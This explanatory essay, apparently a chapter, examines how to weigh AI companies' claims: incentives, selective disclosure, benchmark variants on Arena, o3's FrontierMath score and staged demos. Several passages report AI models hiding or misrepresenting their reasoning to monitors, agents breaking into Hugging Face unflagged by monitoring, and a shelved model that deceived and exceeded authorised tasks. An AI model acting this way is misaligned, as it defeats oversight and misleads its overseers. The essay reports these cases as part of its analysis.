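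### Which way an AI company is biased

Insiders have a reason to overstate what their system can do when they speak to investors. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, so a claim that raises the share price by 1% would add about $17.5 billion to its value. Customers will also pay more for a more capable model, and talented researchers would rather work on the best one.

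Companies can be biased towards understating a model's capabilities to regulators. Admitting that a model has a dangerous capability may oblige the company to report it, add safeguards or postpone a launch. The company's own rules can have the same effect. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, which gives staff who want to launch a reason to hope that a model falls just short of a threshold. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who thinks outsiders cannot fully rely on AI companies to report on their models' safety. Chan suspects that the tests companies publish before a launch have not reflected how they use the models internally.

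A public statement reaches investors and regulators at once. Jiang describes a 1994 analysis of a manager who wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news, and so announces a range. Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", also gives a range. It was impressive enough for investors but stayed below a round number that might have worried regulators. This does not prove a motive, since a company that was unsure of the figure might also have given a range.

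### Admission or advertisement?

When a company calls its own model dangerous, some people treat the warning as an admission against interest. It invites regulation and lawsuits, frightens cautious customers and makes a launch harder to justify, and if the company also holds the model back, it loses sales. They reason that a company that cared only about money would keep quiet, so the warning is probably sincere.

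Others treat a company's warning about its own model as advertising. A model that can break into a bank's computers can presumably also write good software, so investors can infer from the warning that the company is ahead. The warning may also make the company look responsible and encourage rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet. Both readings came up in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026.

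The argument that insiders' warnings are advertising is stronger for claims about a model's power than for claims about a company's control over it. A company flatters itself when it says its model is too good at hacking to release, but it is hard to see which customer would be attracted by an admission that its monitoring missed what the model was doing. OpenAI made such an admission after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gioino, OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. This admission deserves more weight than a general warning, though somewhat less than if OpenAI had volunteered it, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

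### What employees told Axios

The warnings that Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 were about both the power of AI models and the difficulty of controlling them. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

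Mills could point to public evidence that the models were powerful. For example, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can check a proof. But she relied on her sources for the claim that the models were hard to control, and she named no test and gave no failure rate. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also cannot tell how many of them had run the models and how many were repeating what colleagues had said.

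OpenAI's spokesperson replied with the point about new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed what the sources said about the models. Both presented their company as careful, which is also how a company would want the public to see it.

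The number of sources is weaker evidence than it looks. The two companies employ thousands of people, so a reporter could probably find two dozen worried ones even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The sources' observations matter more. Staff at rival companies work with different models, so if they independently saw similar failures, that would be good evidence of a real problem. But they move in the same circles and may have influenced each other. Their conclusion that nobody can safely release such models is less reliable, because it is a judgement about what future safety research can achieve. Mills reports that insiders disagree about whether the problem is fixable.

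### What employees stand to gain

Many employees own shares in their company, so they gain financially if it succeeds. The Axios story appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. An Anthropic shareholder who tells a reporter that the best models may never go on sale risks her own money, unless investors notice only that the models are "far more powerful" than the public ones.

Loyalty and fear of reprisal usually encourage silence. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Outsiders should therefore not infer much from how few employees complain in public. Anonymity reduces the fear, but it also means nobody can hold the source to account for a false alarm.

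People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are also more likely to join an AI company than people who think it overrated. An insider may therefore have thought highly of AI before she saw any private evidence. Insiders' surprise is more informative. Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and a result that shocks people who already expected rapid progress is probably a large one.

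Insiders also want to seem competent. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model an adviser who may be good or bad at the job and whose question may have no available answer. Only good advisers know the answer, and only when the question is answerable. Saying "I don't know" therefore makes an adviser look worse, so one who cares only about reputation will prefer to guess. Checking later whether the advice was right does not solve this, because a guess may turn out correct. But honesty becomes possible if the client can find out whether the question was answerable, since only good advisers can recognise an unanswerable question. When an employee confidently describes what next year's model will do, it is worth asking other specialists whether anyone could know that yet.

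### Actions that cost something

If claims are free to make, an outsider may learn more from what a company gives up than from what it says. The best signals cost more to send when the message is false. A long warranty, for instance, costs a manufacturer little if its machines rarely break but is ruinous if they often do. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses a different signal, in which the speaker wastes money. Wasting money costs the same whether or not the message is true, so it is harder to say what this signal proves.

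In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had little reason to cancel the launch of a model that behaved well, so the cancellation is strong evidence that the model had a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety before profit, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November.

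On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of six weeks.

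The estimate measures the delay's effect on the world, not its effect on Anthropic. Still, a company that can continue most of its research has not given up much. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed either. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, although other news may have hidden any effect of the delay. Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is probably better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic loses sales while it lasts and outsiders can see whether the company keeps its word.

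### What legal penalties add

Legal penalties for lying can make a claim better evidence by deterring false ones. Suppose that every start-up selling a shopping app would claim that the app works without human help, whether or not it does. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives an investor no evidence either way. If fear of prosecution stops three quarters of the false claims and none of the true ones, the ratio rises to 4. An investor who began at even odds should then be 80% confident that the claim is true.

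In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases. According to the prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of them, and contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

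The alleged lie was about how many purchases the software completed, and the company's own records could disprove it. Prosecutors would have had much more trouble with a prediction that AI would soon transform shopping. Jiang similarly distinguishes the reports that American companies must file about major events, which others can partly verify, from earnings forecasts, which a "safe harbour" rule partly protects from lawsuits. An outsider should therefore trust a precise statement about the present in a company's legal filings more than its chief executive's predictions in an interview.

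Penalties have limits even for precise claims. If the charges against Saniger are true, the threat of prison did not deter him, and Nate had been out of money for more than two years by the time prosecutors acted. Penalties may also be too small. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

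These laws also do more to prevent lies than to prevent silence. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists have mostly studied two extremes, cheap talk and situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Strict enforcement moves AI companies from the first towards the second, where the outsider still has to wonder what a company has left out.

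## Discounting results the company chose to show

A company can mislead people with true results if it withholds others that would change their conclusions. Economists call this *selective disclosure*. Outsiders cannot see what the company withheld, but they can allow for it by asking how likely the company would be to have good results to show even if its system were poor.

### How much one success is worth

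Suppose a ready system completes a certain kind of task 90% of the time, and an unready one 30% of the time. An outsider starts 20% confident that a system is ready, or odds of 1 to 4. The outsider then picks a task of this kind at random and watches the system complete it. This success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the outsider should be about 43% confident.

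Now suppose that the company makes ten attempts in private and shows the outsider one success. The outsider has learned only that at least one attempt in ten succeeded. That is almost certain if the system is ready, but it is also very likely if the system is not:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.03, so the outsider's estimate should stay at about 20%, even if the success they watched was exactly the same as before.

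| What the outsider sees | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the system is ready |
|---|---|---|
| One success on a random trial | 3 | 43% |
| One success picked from two attempts | 1.94 | 33% |
| One success picked from five attempts | 1.20 | 23% |
| One success picked from ten attempts | 1.03 | 20% |
| Three successes picked from ten attempts | 1.62 | 29% |
| Three successes out of three, on tasks the outsider chose | 27 | 87% |

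Three successes picked from ten attempts are weaker evidence that a system is ready than one success on a random trial. If the company had shown all ten attempts and seven had failed, the outsider would have been almost certain that the system was not ready, because that result is about 30,000 times more probable for an unready system than for a ready one.

Usually the outsider doesn't know how many attempts there were. Suppose the company is equally likely to have made one attempt or ten. The chance that it has a success to show is then 95% if the system is ready and about 64% if it is not. That is a ratio of 1.5, which puts the outsider's confidence that the system is ready at 27%. Even 27% may be too high, since a company whose system keeps failing has more reason to keep trying.

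These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the outsider's three tasks are so alike that a system which can do one can do them all, three successes are little more evidence than one. Retrying also helps a company less if its system always fails on the same tasks. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and concluded that 100 more runs would not uncover a "gold mine" of further problems it could solve.

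Selection matters much less when a poor system would almost never succeed. If an incapable system had a one-in-a-million chance of proving some theorem on each attempt, its chance of producing a proof in ten attempts would still be only about one in 100,000. A company that publishes a correct proof of a famous open problem has therefore shown that its system is capable, even if it hid many failures. But because the proof doesn't show how often the system fails, it doesn't establish that the system is ready for a job in which every failure costs money.

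### Why silence ought to be bad news

According to a well-known argument, companies cannot get away with hiding bad results. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. In their argument, unlike in cheap talk, the company cannot lie and can only prove what it knows or keep quiet.

Suppose every AI company has taken the same test, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers know all this. If no company published its score, buyers would assume each had scored 50, so any company that scored more than 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent companies had scored less than 50 and would assume 25. Companies that scored between 25 and 50 would now gain by publishing, then those between 12.5 and 25, and so on until only a company that scored 0 had no reason to publish. By treating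 silence as bad news, buyers therefore force every company to disclose its score.

The argument fails if buyers don't know whether a company has a result to hide. Gao credits this point to Dye, who showed in 1985 that a company with a bad result can then pass for one with no result. If only half of the companies have taken the test, those that scored less than about 41 will keep quiet, and buyers will rate every silent company at about 41. Buyers will then greatly overrate a company that scored 10 and underrate the companies that never took the test, which would have scored 50 on average. If nine companies in ten have taken the test, hiding is harder, and only those that scored less than 24 will keep quiet.

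An AI company usually has thousands of results rather than one, and Gao's model covers this case. Suppose a company shows an outsider 30 runs, of which 27 succeeded. A ready system, which succeeds 90% of the time, would typically produce this record in 30 runs. An unready system, which succeeds 30% of the time, would typically produce 27 successes and 63 failures in 90 runs, and the company could delete 60 of the failures. Gao calls this an *imitation strategy* because the company trims its data to look like the untrimmed record of a better system. The three remaining failures make the record look honest, but they are not evidence that it is complete.

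Deleting failures shortens the record, which gives the outsider some protection. If the outsider knows that the company cannot have made more than 300 runs, an unready system would have succeeded about 90 times at most. By deleting failures, the company could show 90 successes in 100 runs, but it could not fake a longer record with the same success rate. A company that shows 270 successes in 300 runs has therefore proved that its system is ready. Without a known limit on runs, the outsider cannot tell how long a record has to be to be convincing. In Gao's model, uncertainty about the amount of data helps companies that have a lot of data and a poor product. It hurts companies with little data, and companies with a good product, because buyers still suspect them even though they disclose everything.

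Announcing a test in advance does not fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a company that publicly commits to one test and reports the result, but can then run more tests in private and publish only the results it likes. If buyers know it could have run at most five more, it can prove it has hidden nothing by publishing five more results, even uninformative ones. If they do not know the limit, they can never be sure they have seen everything.

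Dai and colleagues also work out when suspicion is justified. Suppose a customer will buy nothing if the chance that a system is good is below a third, sign a small contract if it is between a third and two thirds, and sign a large one if it is higher. If the customer puts that chance at 50% after the announced test, the company has a reason to keep testing in private and reveal only a result that wins the large contract. If the customer puts it at 75%, the company already has the large contract and gains nothing by selectively revealing more results. An outsider should therefore be most suspicious when a little more good news would change the decision.

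Dai and colleagues had drug companies in mind. They cite a finding that, of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to American regulators in 2018 and 2019, only 41% were reported within the required year. Merck delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Sponsors had a legal duty to report these trials, but AI companies have no comparable duty to publish every benchmark they run.

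### Whether people read silence correctly

The argument for full disclosure also assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and the other had to act on whatever they received. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

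Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much the informed players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the others to react, and on average they were right to expect that withholding would work. The game was simple, and professional investors might do better than its players. But people who judge AI companies rarely get the feedback that helped the players. When a company leaves a benchmark out of an announcement, outsiders may never learn how its model scored, or that they were too trusting.

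Hearing from the company's critics as well may not correct the error. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of the evidence has a value of 9 and the rest a value of 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. An audience that gives both sides equal space and averages what it sees gets 6.5. A newspaper that prints one success and one failure of an AI system makes the same mistake if the system fails four times as often as it succeeds.

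### How accurate published scores are

Companies can choose which results to show without inflating them, and some evidence suggests that AI companies report individual scores accurately. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores with its measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and checked whether the gap between the two scores was larger than chance could explain.

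| Model | Company's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps between the companies' scores and Epoch's was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Six of the eight companies' scores were higher than Epoch's, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the companies about one time in seven. The comparison rules out gross inflation of these scores, but it was too imprecise to detect inflation of two or three points, because Epoch's own scores had standard errors of that size.

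Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Mistral's model scored far lower than the others, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict for a company that did not publish its score, but it was also the oldest of the eight.

Companies had reason to report their GPQA scores honestly. Anyone can run the test on a public model at little cost, so a company that inflated its score would expect to be caught. Companies don't face that risk when the model is unreleased or the test is private. Checking published scores also doesn't show which other tests companies ran and left out.

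### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A company can also choose which model it enters in a test. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, people type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model on how often it won and how strong its opponents were. Companies advertise high positions on its leaderboard.

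Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and could choose which to make public. Between January and March 2025, they counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They counted another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

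This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If a company tests N identical versions and publishes the highest score, then for any N of two or more:

E(highest of N scores) > E(a single score)

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that entered 27 identical models and published the best score would gain about 20 points on average from luck alone.

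LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher of two scores benefits even when the difference is due to chance. LMArena had a better argument about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for this in its simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, and LMArena called the spread of scores behind the simulation arbitrary. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new people voted on the published model.

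LMArena also argued that choosing the best version gives users a better model. That depends on what the version is best at. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had both looked strong in internal tests, and the versions' scores differed by 38 points. A company that relies on Arena to choose will release the version that Arena's voters like most, which may not be the one that works best in a hospital or a tax office. Private tests also give a company voters' requests, which it can use as training data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

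Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had complained to the organisers about how seldom its model appeared. LMArena was defending its reputation, and it said that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. But neither side denies that companies tested several versions before publishing one. They disagree mainly about how large an advantage this gave and whether all companies had the same chance to use it.

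The rules have since changed in part. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. But Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, which should remove most of the luck. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score whatever the result. An outsider should therefore give a settled score more weight than one from launch week.

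A company may put one version of a model on the leaderboard and release another. People accused Meta of doing this with Llama 4, and Meta denied it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score had still passed Epoch's check, so an accurate score on one test is only limited evidence of how the company handled another.

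### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. It scored slightly more than 25% on FrontierMath, which looked like a huge advance because models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The test seemed unusually trustworthy because Epoch AI had built it from new, unpublished problems that no model could have been trained on.

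But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems, and the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

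Once OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch could test it, and the model scored about 10%, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*. There are several innocent explanations for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and that its figure may come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 before its release, and BusinessGhana quotes it as saying that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use.

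A less innocent possibility is that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems it could see. Epoch's result is some evidence against this. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far more than 10%. The result does not settle whether the December version was trained on them, since nobody outside OpenAI could test that version on FrontierMath. It also does not rule out subtler help. For example, engineers who can see a test may choose the version of a model that does best on it, as companies could on Arena.

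OpenAI's December results included a lower score that roughly matched the 10% Epoch later found, along with the 25% that o3 scored using much more computing power. Both numbers were probably accurate, but the comparison was misleading because the audience heard o3's score with the extra computing power next to other models' scores under ordinary conditions. The 25% was worth taking seriously as evidence of whether AI could *ever* solve such problems, but anyone deciding what they could buy the following spring should have used the 10%.

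The test was also less reliable than it seemed at the time. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after that date are not comparable. OpenAI also still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### The highest score at any effort

OpenAI now discloses that it reports its models' best results. A note on its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra explained that scores were "the maximum at any effort". Readers who see the note know how OpenAI chose the figures, but that choice can make a large difference. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with a particularly powerful scaffold, and at 63% with the standard one. Even with the standard scaffold, Astra scored well ahead of every other public model.

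Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed some scores after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. That part has only 41 private problems, so the drop of almost ten points amounts to four problems. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model and settings, and that it made the changes to give its best estimates.

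Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, which counts against the idea that OpenAI adjusted every figure to flatter itself. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often move in the last hours before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a result to report what they changed about the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious, because a company that wants a better number can quickly rerun a test under new conditions. They complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is larger than chance would explain.

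### When the company wants a low score

The incentive reverses when a company wants to show that its model is not dangerous. The company now benefits if the model fails a test, and the easiest way to get a failure is not to try very hard. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a well-run hacking test 90% of the time but a badly run one only 20% of the time, and a harmless model would always fail both. A harmless model is then 10 times as likely as a dangerous one to fail the well-run test, but only 1.25 times as likely to fail the badly run one, so failing the badly run test is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

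In 2025 a critic who went through the leading companies' safety reports concluded that most of the reports did not support their own claims. The main complaint was that companies published scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have led it to call the model dangerous. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores for comparison. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for dangerous biological and hacking abilities but published no results.

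The critic also found signs that companies' tests had understated what their models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had been too weak to establish that. On some AI research tasks, one Claude model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, although the previous model had already scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then raised it to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

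A test for danger should often allow the system several attempts. A criminal can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure of the threat. A customer who needs the system to work every time should look at the average instead. The same number can therefore overstate the system's ability for one purpose and understate it for another, and an outsider has to know which impression the company would prefer to give.

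None of this proves that companies weaken their tests on purpose. Good elicitation takes time, and staff hurrying to launch a model may run a poor test without meaning to. A company that believed its model was harmless would also see little reason to spend weeks trying to prove otherwise. Either way, a low score means little to outsiders until the company shows how hard it tried to get a higher one.

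Reporting has improved unevenly since 2025. In its 2026 reports on the risks of automated research, Anthropic argues from evidence to a conclusion, so outsiders such as METR can criticise the reasoning. SB 53 has also added penalties for false statements. But the gaps Reuel and Hardy found in OpenAI's report on Astra are the same kind as those in 2025 reports.

In the Astra announcement, OpenAI first gave its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 5.5% on its own version of a hacking test called ExploitBench, then changed this to 11.5%. It told Forlini that it might change the figure back, because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy. The 5.5% is more useful to a customer comparing products, but an official who wants to know what OpenAI's own staff, or someone who stole the model, could do with it needs the 11.5%.

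## Judging a demonstration

A demonstration persuades people in a way that a benchmark score does not, because they watch the system do the job. But the company usually still chooses which result to show. It picks the task and the setting, and if the demonstration is filmed, it also picks the take. One success selected from ten hidden attempts is as weak as evidence on film as it is in a table of scores. Viewers may also doubt whether the AI system or a person did the work, which is rarely a concern with scores.

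### Seven questions to ask

The success rate comes last in this list because it means little until the other six questions have answers.

1. Who chose the task? A bad answer is that the company did, from a range of tasks on which its system performs very unevenly. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google's own figures for a robot hand in July 2026. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. A film of the first task would give viewers no hint of the second.
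2. Was the task new to the system? A bad answer is that the system had rehearsed with the same objects in the same room, but the company implies it would work anywhere. Rehearsal is fair if the job itself never changes, as in some factories. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, took the harder course of testing a model in 30 homes that it had never seen. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Figure reported a success rate of 56%, against 9% for the same system without its new form of advance training.
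3. How many attempts did the company make? A bad answer is silence, or a count that starts only once the rehearsals are over.
4. Did anyone cut the film or speed it up? A cut can hide a failure, a long pause or someone putting the objects back in place. Speeding up a film hides how slow the system is, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by a company that tests robots, described robots as still slow in November 2026. A bad answer is a string of short clips with no note of the playback speed.
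5. Was a person steering? Controlling a robot from a distance is called *teleoperation*. When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a home robot made by the company 1X, in October 2025, a voice explained that it belonged to a remote operator in another room. Recordings of operators at work become training data, so makers have an honest reason to steer their robots and plenty of film of it. A bad answer is that the robot is "AI-powered", which may be true even if a person is doing the work.
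6. What counts as a failure? A bad answer is that only a complete breakdown does. In its test in 30 homes, Figure counted an attempt as failed if a person had to step in for safety.
7. What is the success rate? A bad answer is an adjective, or a number of successes without the number of attempts.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla published a film of almost four minutes in which a Model X drove along side streets and a highway and into a parking lot. The man in the driver's seat never touched the wheel. According to a caption, he was "only there for legal reasons", and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that the car had driven with "no human input at all". Carpenter (2023) recalls in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* that the driving looked flawless.

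The public did not learn how Tesla had made the film until years later. In 2021 The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the shoot. In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story, he said Tesla had used a 3D map of a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto, and drivers had taken control during test runs. He also said that a car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking itself with nobody inside.

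Elluswamy also said that the film did not show what customers' cars could do at the time, and that its purpose was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Tesla settled the lawsuit in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury in that case considered whether the film had misled anyone.

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver and also rely on detailed maps, so using a map was not in itself cheating. The final take may also be an accurate record of one trip. The caption is much harder to defend, because it told viewers that the car did not need the man in the driver's seat, although it had needed him on the test runs. Someone who knew about those runs would have concluded that the car could sometimes complete a route its makers had prepared, but most viewers heard only that "Tesla drives itself" and would have thought it much more capable than that.

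An outsider in 2016 could not have discovered the crash, but they could have noticed that Tesla had chosen the route, mentioned no other attempts and given no success rate. They could also have compared the caption with Tesla's warnings to customers that they had to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Google's 2023 Gemini video

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a film in which a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures while a voice comments. The model seemed to be watching live video, listening and answering in real time.

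In fact, Google's staff had given the model still images from the footage, along with typed prompts. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, pointed this out the day after the launch, and Google confirmed it. A note under the video on YouTube admitted that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the stills or the typing.

Google had also published an article on how it made the film, and the article shows how much help the model received. In the film, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and the voice recognises the game. In the article, the model receives pictures of all three gestures together, a question about what the person is doing, and a hint that it is a game. A human had therefore already done a large part of the task by choosing the three useful moments from a video and recognising that they belonged together.

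Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and answers were real and that the film illustrated what people might build with the model. His defence is close to Elluswamy's of the Tesla film, and it is about half right. The film was fair evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures when someone asked it carefully, but no evidence that it could follow a live scene or decide for itself when to speak, which was what had impressed people.

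In May 2024, Google showed a prototype called Project Astra answering spoken questions about whatever a phone's camera was pointing at, and said it had filmed the demonstration in real time and in single takes. By the following spring, people could point their own phones at things and talk to Gemini about them.

### Tesla's robots at the October 2024 event

A live demonstration can't be edited, but it can still have a hidden operator. In October 2024 Tesla invited guests to a film studio near Los Angeles to see its planned robotaxi. *Elon Musk's Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla's robo-taxi unveil* (Hetzner, 2024) describes how half a dozen of the company's humanoid Optimus robots walked through the crowd, poured drinks, chatted and played rock-paper-scissors. Musk told the guests that the robots would walk among them and predicted that Optimus would be the biggest product ever, but he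 did not mention that people were controlling them.

Remote staff were speaking for the robots and moving them with motion-capture suits. Bloomberg later reported that the robots could walk without outside control but that staff remotely oversaw many of their interactions with guests. At least one invited analyst noticed the human help. Another guest found out by asking a robot, whose operator replied, "Today I'm assisted by a human."

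The investor Josh Wolfe thought the remote control was worth celebrating but called it "totally dishonest" to present the robots as autonomous. Omar Qazi, a prominent Tesla supporter, agreed that people were moving the robots but still found them impressive, and challenged critics to build one that could walk through a crowd without hurting anyone.

Qazi had a point about the hardware, since balance and safe movement are hard problems. But Musk's case to investors also depended on autonomy. He had said that Optimus could one day make Tesla worth $25 trillion, and a robot that needs a full-time operator saves very little labour. The event gave good evidence about the robot's hardware but almost none about its autonomy. In January 2026, 15 months after the event, Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus to any material extent.

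### The robot videos of 2026

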